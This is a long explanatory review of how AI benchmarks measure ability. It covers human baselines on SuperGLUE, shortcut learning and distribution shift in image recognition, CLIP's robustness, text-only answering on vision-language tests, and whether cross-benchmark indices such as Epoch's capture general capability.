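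Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, tried to show that the winner depends on the kind of average, but the ranking changed because of their choice of tasks. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* task scores and takes the *n*th root, so one poor score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. This put people ahead on SuperGLUE, 88.7 to 87.6. Their calculation included two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the official score, and people did better on both. With those sets included, people also win on the ordinary average, 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks alone, the combined DeBERTa models still win on the geometric mean, 89.9 to 89.1.

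### One person or a vote of five

Nangia and Bowman's "human" is a committee of five. That matters a great deal. Suppose a task has two choices and each of five people is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

A system that scores 90% therefore beats each of the five people but loses to their majority vote. With three people, the vote would be right about 94% of the time, so a system at 95% would beat three people's vote but lose to five people's. Real people tend to get the same items wrong, so voting helps less than this, but it can still add several points.

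SuperGLUE mixed these methods. Most of its human scores come from votes, but its WiC score is an average of individuals, who scored between 79% and 82%. It is the lowest human score apart from MultiRC's, and a vote would probably have raised it.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes another way that ambiguous items help systems. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some would say it does, and neither side has misread anything. A person taking the test gives their own opinion, while a system trained on thousands of labelled examples learns which opinion the labellers usually hold. Suppose 20% of the items are like this, people split 60 to 40 on them, and the official label follows the majority. A careful reader who makes no mistakes on the other items will score 0.80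 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92%, while a system that always predicts the majority view can get 100%. The 20% figure is realistic, since the paper cites a study that found about that share of significantly ambiguous examples across several inference datasets.

### Objections to "superhuman"

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, went through the human baselines of SuperGLUE and SQuAD task by task. By then the best systems were ahead of people on six of ten SuperGLUE tasks, counting the two diagnostic sets, and people had fallen to eighth on the overall leaderboard. The paper's main complaints are these:

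- **Different items.** Systems answered the whole test set and people only a part of it, in the case of BoolQ about 3%.
- **Pay.** Workers on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team ran itself. For MultiRC the pay is unknown.
- **Wrong labels.** One MultiRC item asks what affects the motion of an object. The official answers mark "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false.
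- **Missing information.** The creators of the datasets often didn't say who the workers were or how they had been trained.

Some of these complaints are more serious than others. Testing people on a random sample of the items makes their score less precise but doesn't lower it on average. Bad labels are a bigger problem, because nobody can get the mass question right by reading well, though a system might learn a pattern in the training data that happens to match the official answer. Low pay may have made people careless, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that it contributed to the large machine lead on ReCoRD, but they had no experiment to show it. The baselines also favoured people in one way, because on most tasks a single system was compared with the vote of several workers.

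Declerck and colleagues also argued that a system with human-level understanding should be able to explain its answers, and that leaderboards test only what a computer can mark. Their evidence for shortcuts was older and included findings by McCoy and colleagues and by Niven and Kao about BERT, a 2018 model that had long since lost the lead.

They concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and added that without a fair comparison nobody could claim that people were still better either. The paper weakens the claim about the score, but it doesn't show that the leading systems read worse than people do. The case for the systems had grown stronger since 2021. People still led the best system on only three of the eight scored tasks: COPA (100 to 99.4), WSC (100 to 98.6) and WiC (80.0 to 77.7). A perfect score on 100 sampled items can occur with a true error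 rate of up to about 3%, so even those leads could be due to chance. By late 2022, systems trained for these tasks gave the official answers about as often as crowd workers did, or more often.

That result was specific to systems fine-tuned on the tasks. Declerck and colleagues quote early results for ChatGPT, which had not been fine-tuned this way. It scored 64.6% on WiC and 58% on COPA, where guessing gives 50% on each.

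### Criteria for a sound benchmark

Bowman and Dahl wanted better tests rather than an end to testing. They proposed four criteria for a benchmark of language understanding:

1. **Validity.** A system should not be able to come near human scores except by showing the language skills in question, across the full range of the language used in that domain.
2. **Reliable labels.** Someone should check the test items thoroughly, remove mistakes and find a proper way to handle real disagreement.
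3. **Statistical power.** The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
4. **Social bias.** A test should not reward a system for relying on harmful stereotypes, for instance about gender.

As systems improve, benchmarks need more test items to detect further gains. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. SuperGLUE's Winograd task has so few items that a single one changes the score by 0.7 points.

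Bowman and Dahl believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. Many of their colleagues had turned to adversarial filtering, but Bowman and Dahl didn't think it would fix the problem. It removes good examples, and it can give a new system a better score for making different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it makes just as many, because filtering removes the items that would reveal the new mistakes.

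### Critics who cited outdated systems

Bowman had helped create both suites and the GLUE baseline, and later in 2021 he criticized the opposite error, understating what AI systems could do. He objected to papers that cited old failures as if they were current, and his objection applies directly to SuperGLUE. On its Winograd task, when systems saw only a few examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa reached 96%. Yet five of the ten conference papers he sampled in 2021 studied only BERT. Newer models such as DeBERTa could run with nearly the same code, so they would often have been easy to include.

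Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. Declerck and colleagues name BERT but don't say how much weaker it was than the best models.

He also thought that exaggerated criticism could backfire. A company that sees a system working well for its purposes will stop listening to researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and may ignore their correct warnings that it treats some groups unfairly. Understating what systems can do also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones.

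None of this supports the claim of superhuman understanding, and Bowman agreed that hype was a serious problem. But critics of DeBERTa or its successors needed to test those systems, because evidence that BERT used shortcuts to get its scores could not show how the newer models got theirs.

### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

GLUE and SuperGLUE were unusual in how much attention they got, but not in how they ended. The 2026 study of 60 language benchmarks by Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues measures saturation by whether the top five models can still be told apart. It takes the difference between the best score and the fifth-best, divides it by the statistical error of that difference to get *R*, and computes

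saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is near 1 when the top models' scores are nearly equal and near 0 when they are far apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To keep a few enormous test sets from dominating, they treated a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, treating the test as about 32 questions gives a saturation index of 0.94 ("very high"), while using all 1,000 gives 0.13 ("low"). When the researchers used the full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

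Hiding the test data made no detectable difference, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The history of GLUE and SuperGLUE supports the same finding. Both kept their test answers secret, and SuperGLUE limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month. Secrecy prevents a system from memorising those answers, but the system can still learn a cue that the training and test data share, and it should still be able to get better at the task.

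Larger test sets and tests curated by experts were less often saturated. Of benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years, though this difference alone is not statistically significant. The researchers add that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, systems have mastered the task.

### What replaced the suites

*GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota, dates the last significant SuperGLUE results, scores of 91.2 to 91.3, to October 2022. Developers of leading models have since moved to MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult mixed tasks), and HELM (several measures for each model instead of one score).

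MMLU and GPQA mostly test specialist knowledge, whereas SuperGLUE tested whether a system could read ordinary English as well as an educated adult. A high score on the newer tests is therefore weak evidence about reading, even though the system has to read the questions. Human baselines didn't improve much. Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues left them out of their definition of saturation because they are often unavailable or measured inconsistently.

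Benchmarks of this kind therefore provide little more support now than in 2021 for the claim that machines understand language better than people, although the systems are far stronger. The newer models were never entered on the old leaderboards, and no suite of eight or nine tasks could represent language understanding in general. A convincing test would give people and current systems the same new items, with trained, well-paid participants and checked labels. It would also report individual human scores alongside the majority vote, so readers could see whether a system had beaten a typical person, the best person or the group's combined answers.

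## Shortcuts and changed conditions in image recognition

AI systems passed the human score on image recognition benchmarks before they did so on language benchmarks. In 2015 the title of a paper by He and colleagues claimed better than human performance on ImageNet. Over the next five years, critics showed that systems of this kind often failed on pictures that people find easy, such as a cow on a beach or a chair seen from an unusual angle. Critics suspected that researchers had tuned their systems to the particular test images, or that the systems had learnt rules that work only on images like those in the test.

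### Shortcuts and overfitting

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. In the simplest example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorts new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes can appear anywhere, it does no better than guessing, because it has learnt positions rather than shapes.

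At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller). People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the data favors that rule over the others. Geirhos and colleagues separate such rules from ordinary overfitting, in which a system fits its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones from the same source:

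| Rule the system has learnt | Training images | New images from the same source | Images under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted rule | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended rule | Works | Works | Works |

An ordinary test set reveals overfitting but not shortcuts. For example, a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learnt to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

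Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology that researchers shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. They add that networks can acquire such abilities, so their argument is mainly about what causes the scores. But they also suggest that overcoming shortcut learning entirely may be impossible, and that opportunities for shortcuts "rarely disappear by adding more data".

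### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks, then the standard systems for images, recognised objects mainly by shape, as people do. To test this, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another, starting from objects and textures that all four networks they tested classified correctly. People and networks then sorted the mixed images into the same 16 categories. The people saw each image for 0.3 seconds and were told that there was no right answer.

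Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

| | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ImageNet itself seems to be part of the reason, since a system can do well on it without using overall shape. The researchers tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

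They then repainted the ImageNet collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. Relying on shape didn't have to reduce accuracy. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs, then again on ordinary ones, scored 76.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the standard network's 76.1%.

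This is good evidence about the cause of the scores, but the mixed images show only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. A network that usually follows texture may still make some use of shape. Texture is also real evidence about an object, so following it is a less serious fault than following the position of a star. The 81% result refutes any claim that these networks couldn't learn to rely on shape, since the same architecture did so once the training images changed.

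### A second test set for ImageNet

To find out whether researchers had tuned their systems to ImageNet's test images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set in four steps:

1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the site that ImageNet had used, from about the same period.
2. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture.
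3. They mixed pictures from the old test set into the grids to learn how often workers selected those.
4. For each category, they drew ten new pictures that workers had selected about as often as the old ones, and removed mistakes by hand.

On the new images, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the two tests into three parts:

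(old test − old source) + (old source − new source) + (new source − new test).

Here "source" means the error a model would have on an unlimited number of images of that kind. Tuning to the test images affects the first bracketed term, a change in the kind of image affects the second, and chance affects the third. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for only about one percentage point.

A single model's drop can't separate tuning from a change in the images, but a comparison of many models can. If tuning had produced the later models' gains, those gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new images. Instead, Recht and colleagues found that

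new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that was 10 points better on the old test was therefore about 11 points better on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the progress on ImageNet was real, but Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have raised all the models' scores by roughly the same amount.

They also made two easier versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs:

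| How the team chose the images | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selected about as often as the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three versions, so a small change in how clearly the pictures showed their categories changed scores by more than ten points. People seem much less sensitive to such changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new ImageNet sets.

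The skeptics were therefore right that the scores overstated how reliably these systems recognised objects, but those who blamed tuning to the test images were probably wrong.

### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet*, another 2019 test, to change the conditions that usually go with an object, whereas Recht's team had tried to change nothing. Workers photographed things in their own homes, following random instructions about the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The test has 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. Systems trained on ImageNet did 40% to 45% worse on those shared categories than on ImageNet itself.

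Barbu and colleagues also guarded against contamination. They released no training data, banned training on the test images, and put a one-pixel red border around each image so that others could recognise a leaked copy.

TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) reported that, with rare exceptions, people have no trouble identifying the objects in ObjectNet's images. But ObjectNet has its own biases. Borji pointed out in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) that it consists of indoor objects that people can move and that many households own. He also questioned some of the labels. According to Taori and colleagues, he still found a substantial drop in performance after accounting for these problems.

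This clearly confirms that ImageNet scores overstated the ability of 2019 systems, but it shows less clearly why. A network may fail to recognise a chair lying on its back because it relied on the floor and the usual angle, or because it never learnt what a chair looks like from underneath. Only the first is a shortcut like the one in the stars and moons example, although both would cause problems in use.

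### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the new test sets too. A higher score on ObjectNet may therefore reflect general progress and say nothing about whether a model copes unusually well with changed conditions. Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness to separate these:

ρ = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the general trend predicts.

The prediction comes from the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, using a line fitted to many standard models. By the formula from Recht's team, a model with 74% on ImageNet should get 1.11 × 74 − 20.2 ≈ 62% on the new test set. If it actually gets 72%, its effective robustness is 72 − 62 = 10 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their trend on a stretched scale, so their values differ slightly from those of a straight line.)

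A model with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice. On one set of video frames, networks trained to withstand deliberate tampering averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate than comparable networks without that training.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Methods that helped with artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, gave little or no protection against natural differences between photographs. Only training on more varied data helped with several of these natural differences, and the notable gains on new datasets were about one or two points. One network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. The researchers expected that a solution would "likely require new algorithmic ideas" as well as more evaluation.

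### What CLIP changed

Seven months later, in February 2021, OpenAI's paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* presented CLIP, a model with far larger gains. CLIP learnt from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. In training, it received an image and had to pick the matching text from 32,768 candidates. To classify an image, it is given the category names and picks the best fit, for example between "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The paper recounts that Joulin and colleagues had already trained networks in 2016 to look at photographs and predict words in their titles, descriptions and hashtags.

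OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement, compares the model with ResNet-101, a standard network that has the same accuracy on ImageNet:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New test set by Recht's team | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Images selected to be hard | 2.7% | 77.1% |

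On the new test set by Recht's team, the straight-line formula predicts 64.4% accuracy for both models. ResNet-101's effective robustness is about zero, and CLIP's is nearly 6 points. The last row exaggerates the contrast because that set contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a closely related model. The last two sets also have only 200 categories, which may be why CLIP scores higher on them than on ImageNet.

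CLIP had not used any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, and OpenAI conjectured that this was why it held up. It compared models trained on a benchmark's own data to a student who studies only past exam questions. To test the conjecture, OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but its average on seven other test sets didn't improve. This fits with the result from Recht's team. Researchers had not overfitted the test images, but systems trained on ImageNet had learnt a good deal that was useful only for photographs like ImageNet's.

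In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's greater robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective. Earlier work had ruled out the amount, since training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

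To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one network on these images with the text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust. They then took 15 million varied web photographs and replaced the captions with category labels, which they found by simple word matching. A network trained on these labels, without any language model, performed as well as one trained with CLIP's method on the same photographs. They concluded that the variety of the training images explained almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use varied images that nobody had labelled.

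The evidence that varied training data explains CLIP's robustness is good, but some of it comes from weak models. The best network trained on the recovered captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 76.2%. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), as its title indicates, defends a role for captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

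CLIP bears on several predictions from 2019 and 2020. Barbu and colleagues had written that "scale is not enough", where scale meant dataset size. If Fang and colleagues are right, that statement holds up, and so does the remark about shortcuts surviving when researchers add more data, as long as the added data is of the same kind. But anyone who took ObjectNet to show a lasting weakness of neural networks was shown to be wrong within about two years. The expectation that new algorithms would be needed also fared poorly, since most of the improvement seems to have come from varied data, though it was CLIP's training method that let OpenAI use that data.

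A skeptic can answer that CLIP succeeded because sketches and odd angles were no longer new to it. Whether an image counts as a distribution shift depends on what a system has trained on, and CLIP trained on images from the web, which has plenty of sketches. OpenAI's announcement partly supports this. CLIP got only 88% on handwritten digits, where people get 99.75%, and OpenAI says that it generalised poorly to images its training data didn't cover. It was also barely better than guessing at counting objects. So the networks still depended on familiar conditions, although their training now covered far more of them.

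### Answering questions about a missing image

Many later systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. Researchers test them much as Kaushik and Lipton tested reading systems, by withholding part of the input. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces this to 2017, when researchers found that models trained on an early set of questions about pictures could give correct answers from the question alone. In 2024 Chen and colleagues addressed the same problem with MMStar, a benchmark that excludes questions a model can answer without the image.

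Many popular tests still contain such questions. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of each item and sampled eight answers. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) did something similar with tests about videos.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the image or video | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 66.7% | *MMGist* |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 51.2% | *MMGist* |
| MMVU (video) | 57.1%, by GPT-5 | *Watch Before You Answer* |
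| VideoMME (video) | 49.6%, by Gemini-2.5-Flash | *Watch Before You Answer* |

*Watch Before You Answer* interprets such results as showing that half the questions in these video tests can be answered from text alone. That share is probably too high, because some of the correct answers are guesses. If every question had four options, a model that could work out a third of the answers from the text and guessed the rest would average 50%. A third is still a large share for a test of vision.

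*MMGist* gives two main reasons why models can answer visual questions without the image or video. The wording or the options may leave only one plausible answer, or the question may ask for a fact the model learned in training. Contamination may also raise scores. Careless testing without the visual input can hide the problem. The VideoMME team reported less than 15% for Gemini-1.5-Pro without the video, while the 2026 experiment got 41.4% from the same model.

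A high score without the image shows that the test is a poor measure of vision, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one. How much the image changes a model's score varies greatly by task. *SurgCheck* (2026) covers questions about surgical images. One model with extra training on such questions scored 79.4 on naming the surgeon's action with the image and 72.6 without it, so most of that score required no vision. The image did help on two kinds of question that required locating or combining things, but the model scored only 20.3 and 16.5 on versions with fewer verbal cues.

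*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found the same unevenness in three newer models. Removing the images lowered their scores by up to 60 points on some tasks, which is evidence against the claim that such models never use what is in a picture. Scores on other tasks barely changed. On one of those tasks, all three models scored zero with and without images, so the lack of change there isn't evidence of a shortcut. A multiple-choice counting task with a fixed layout gives clearer evidence of one, because Gemma4-31B scored 100% on it without the images.

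Some tests check whether a model recognises when an image doesn't contain the answer. Their makers have repeated the mistakes of the early inference datasets. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) measures how well the question text alone separates answerable from unanswerable items, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Two parts of an existing benchmark scored 100% and 99.8%, because its makers had created the unanswerable items by removing options or using stock phrases. On a new test, VAD-R, the same check gave 48% for the text alone and 47% for the image alone. Neither one separates the items by itself, but a model given both could still find a shortcut in how they combine.

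## Whether any benchmark can measure general ability

Critics found faults in SQuAD, GLUE and ImageNet that better tests could in principle avoid. Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no such improvement could make a test measure general ability in language or vision. Their title comes from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street monster, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Some of its rooms are oddly specific (the Carrot Room) and others are vague (the Tall Hall). When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

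### The argument from the museum

Their main examples were ImageNet and the GLUE suites. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Researchers first adopted shared benchmarks for narrow, practical jobs such as transcribing speech, where anyone could check whether the test resembled the job. "General language understanding" is not a job, so there is nothing to check the test against.
2. A test of a general ability should take its tasks from a theory of that ability, or at least choose them systematically. The makers of these benchmarks used what was convenient. ImageNet's categories came from 12 branches of an English word database, and range from dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's makers chose from their colleagues' suggestions, partly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats.
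3. Every dataset reflects the place and people it came from. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. If its makers had searched the web in Hindi, its pictures of weddings and spices would have looked very different.
4. Calling a test "general" hides these limits, and then researchers and companies treat a high score as the goal. Microsoft called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI". The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing.
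5. A dataset therefore cannot embody general ability. Adding tasks won't help, just as adding rooms wouldn't help the museum.

Raji and colleagues wrote that they "do not deny the utility of such benchmarks" and called good benchmarks critical to progress, but they wanted each one tied to a concrete task. For broader questions, they recommended other methods, such as audits, error analysis, and test items systematically designed to cover a skill.

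The points about skewed data and misuse are well supported, and they hold whether or not general ability can be measured. But the conclusion doesn't follow just from datasets being finite. A poll of a thousand people can describe a country because pollsters know roughly who lives there and can sample them at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that general ability covers, so the argument depends mostly on the choice of tasks being arbitrary.

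Human intelligence tests have the same weakness, and psychologists have a standard answer to it. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. If so, the choice of tasks matters less, since another arbitrary set would rank people in much the same order. The museum argument therefore suggests that AI systems' scores on arbitrary tests should correlate weakly and predict little. This is the part of Raji and colleagues' case that data can check, though they did not make that prediction themselves, and they could fairly say that agreement between tests doesn't excuse what all the tests leave out.

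### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores follow bell-shaped distributions, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

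Some of this agreement arises because models have improved over time. Almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 model, so benchmarks with results spanning many years will correlate with one another. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are closely related among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but the relation mostly disappears among ten-year-olds. Epoch acknowledges this problem and adds that the estimates use relatively few models, as few as five for some pairs of benchmarks.

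In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample of over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for openly available systems. They concluded that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related. They also found that leaderboard items are not independent, so a test with thousands of items may contain less information than its size suggests.

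On this evidence, the scores agree with one another far more than we would expect if the museum argument were right. It is less clear how much of that agreement would remain among models released within the same few months.

### How the Epoch index works

Epoch uses this agreement to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is useful because no benchmark lasts long and few models are tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but the index links them through models released in between, which have usually been tested on benchmarks shared with each.

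Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* determines how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of all three, for every model and benchmark at once, that best fit the known scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or anyone's prior judgment of which benchmarks are hard.

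Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) show what the slope does. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI of visual puzzles.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch adjusts the scores before fitting. On a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, a score of 25% counts as zero. Epoch also corrects for known errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% on its easier tiers, so Epoch rescales those scores to make the highest achievable score count as 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including SuperGLUE and MMLU.

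Epoch's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model can do. They used one for simplicity and to see whether it would work.

It worked fairly well. The model's single number accounted on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Those figures are inflated because Ho and colleagues had fitted the index to the same scores. A better test used time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in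 the logarithm of time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, and a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

The scores therefore predict something beyond the benchmarks, although the index and time horizons match more easily because both rise with release date. A close match today would be weaker evidence because the current index includes METR's time horizons among its benchmarks.

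### Whether laboratories produce the agreement

A skeptic can reply that scores rise together because all the leading laboratories train for the same things. If a company buys training material for mathematics, coding and science exams in the same year, its next model will improve at all three, even if the skills have nothing in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One component accounted for about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and similar in size, as one would expect of a general ability. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting on a computer over many steps but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The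 five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

The post describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models looked more like the deep one, since training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

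Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step computer work, and the gains did not carry over to advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern, in which Claude models did better than their index values predicted on a coding test and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent world.

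The obvious experiment is to write a benchmark for an unusual skill, keep it out of training data, and see whether models' scores on it follow the general component. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what the models were trained on. New tests also attract more attention when the best models fail them, which creates a selection problem.

The reply stands until somebody does this convincingly, and it matters most for tasks that no laboratory has prepared for. A high index value is a reason to expect good work on those tasks if one ability drives the scores, but not if separate investments drive them. Epoch AI concedes the narrower point that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks and so get a higher index value than the models deserve. It sees some evidence that makers of openly available models do this more aggressively.

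### Construct validity and the names of tests

Strong agreement between benchmarks helps anyone who wants to measure general ability, but it is a problem for tests that claim to measure a specific one. Only about half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. A full case for validity requires a clear definition of the ability and items that cover it. Scores should also agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and noticeably less with those on tests of different abilities. Epoch's correlations are weak evidence of that last difference. They are 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, so a mathematics score predicts coding scores nearly as well as it predicts scores on other mathematics tests.

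Safety benchmarks have the same problem. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding by Ren and colleagues that many widely used safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Eriksson and colleagues attribute much of the problem to missing definitions, citing a close study of four social bias tests whose makers had not clearly defined a stereotype.

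Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to measure what tests demand, item by item. They adapted a list of abilities from psychology and AI research, which is close to what Raji and colleagues had found missing. Their method works like this:

1. They define 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other people's minds. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with example questions at every level.
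2. GPT-4o rates each test item on every scale. The researchers applied this to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and checked a sample against the agreed ratings of five people.
3. A model answers the items. For each scale and level, the researchers keep only items that demand no more than that level of anything else.
4. The model's ability on the scale is the level at which it gets half the items right.

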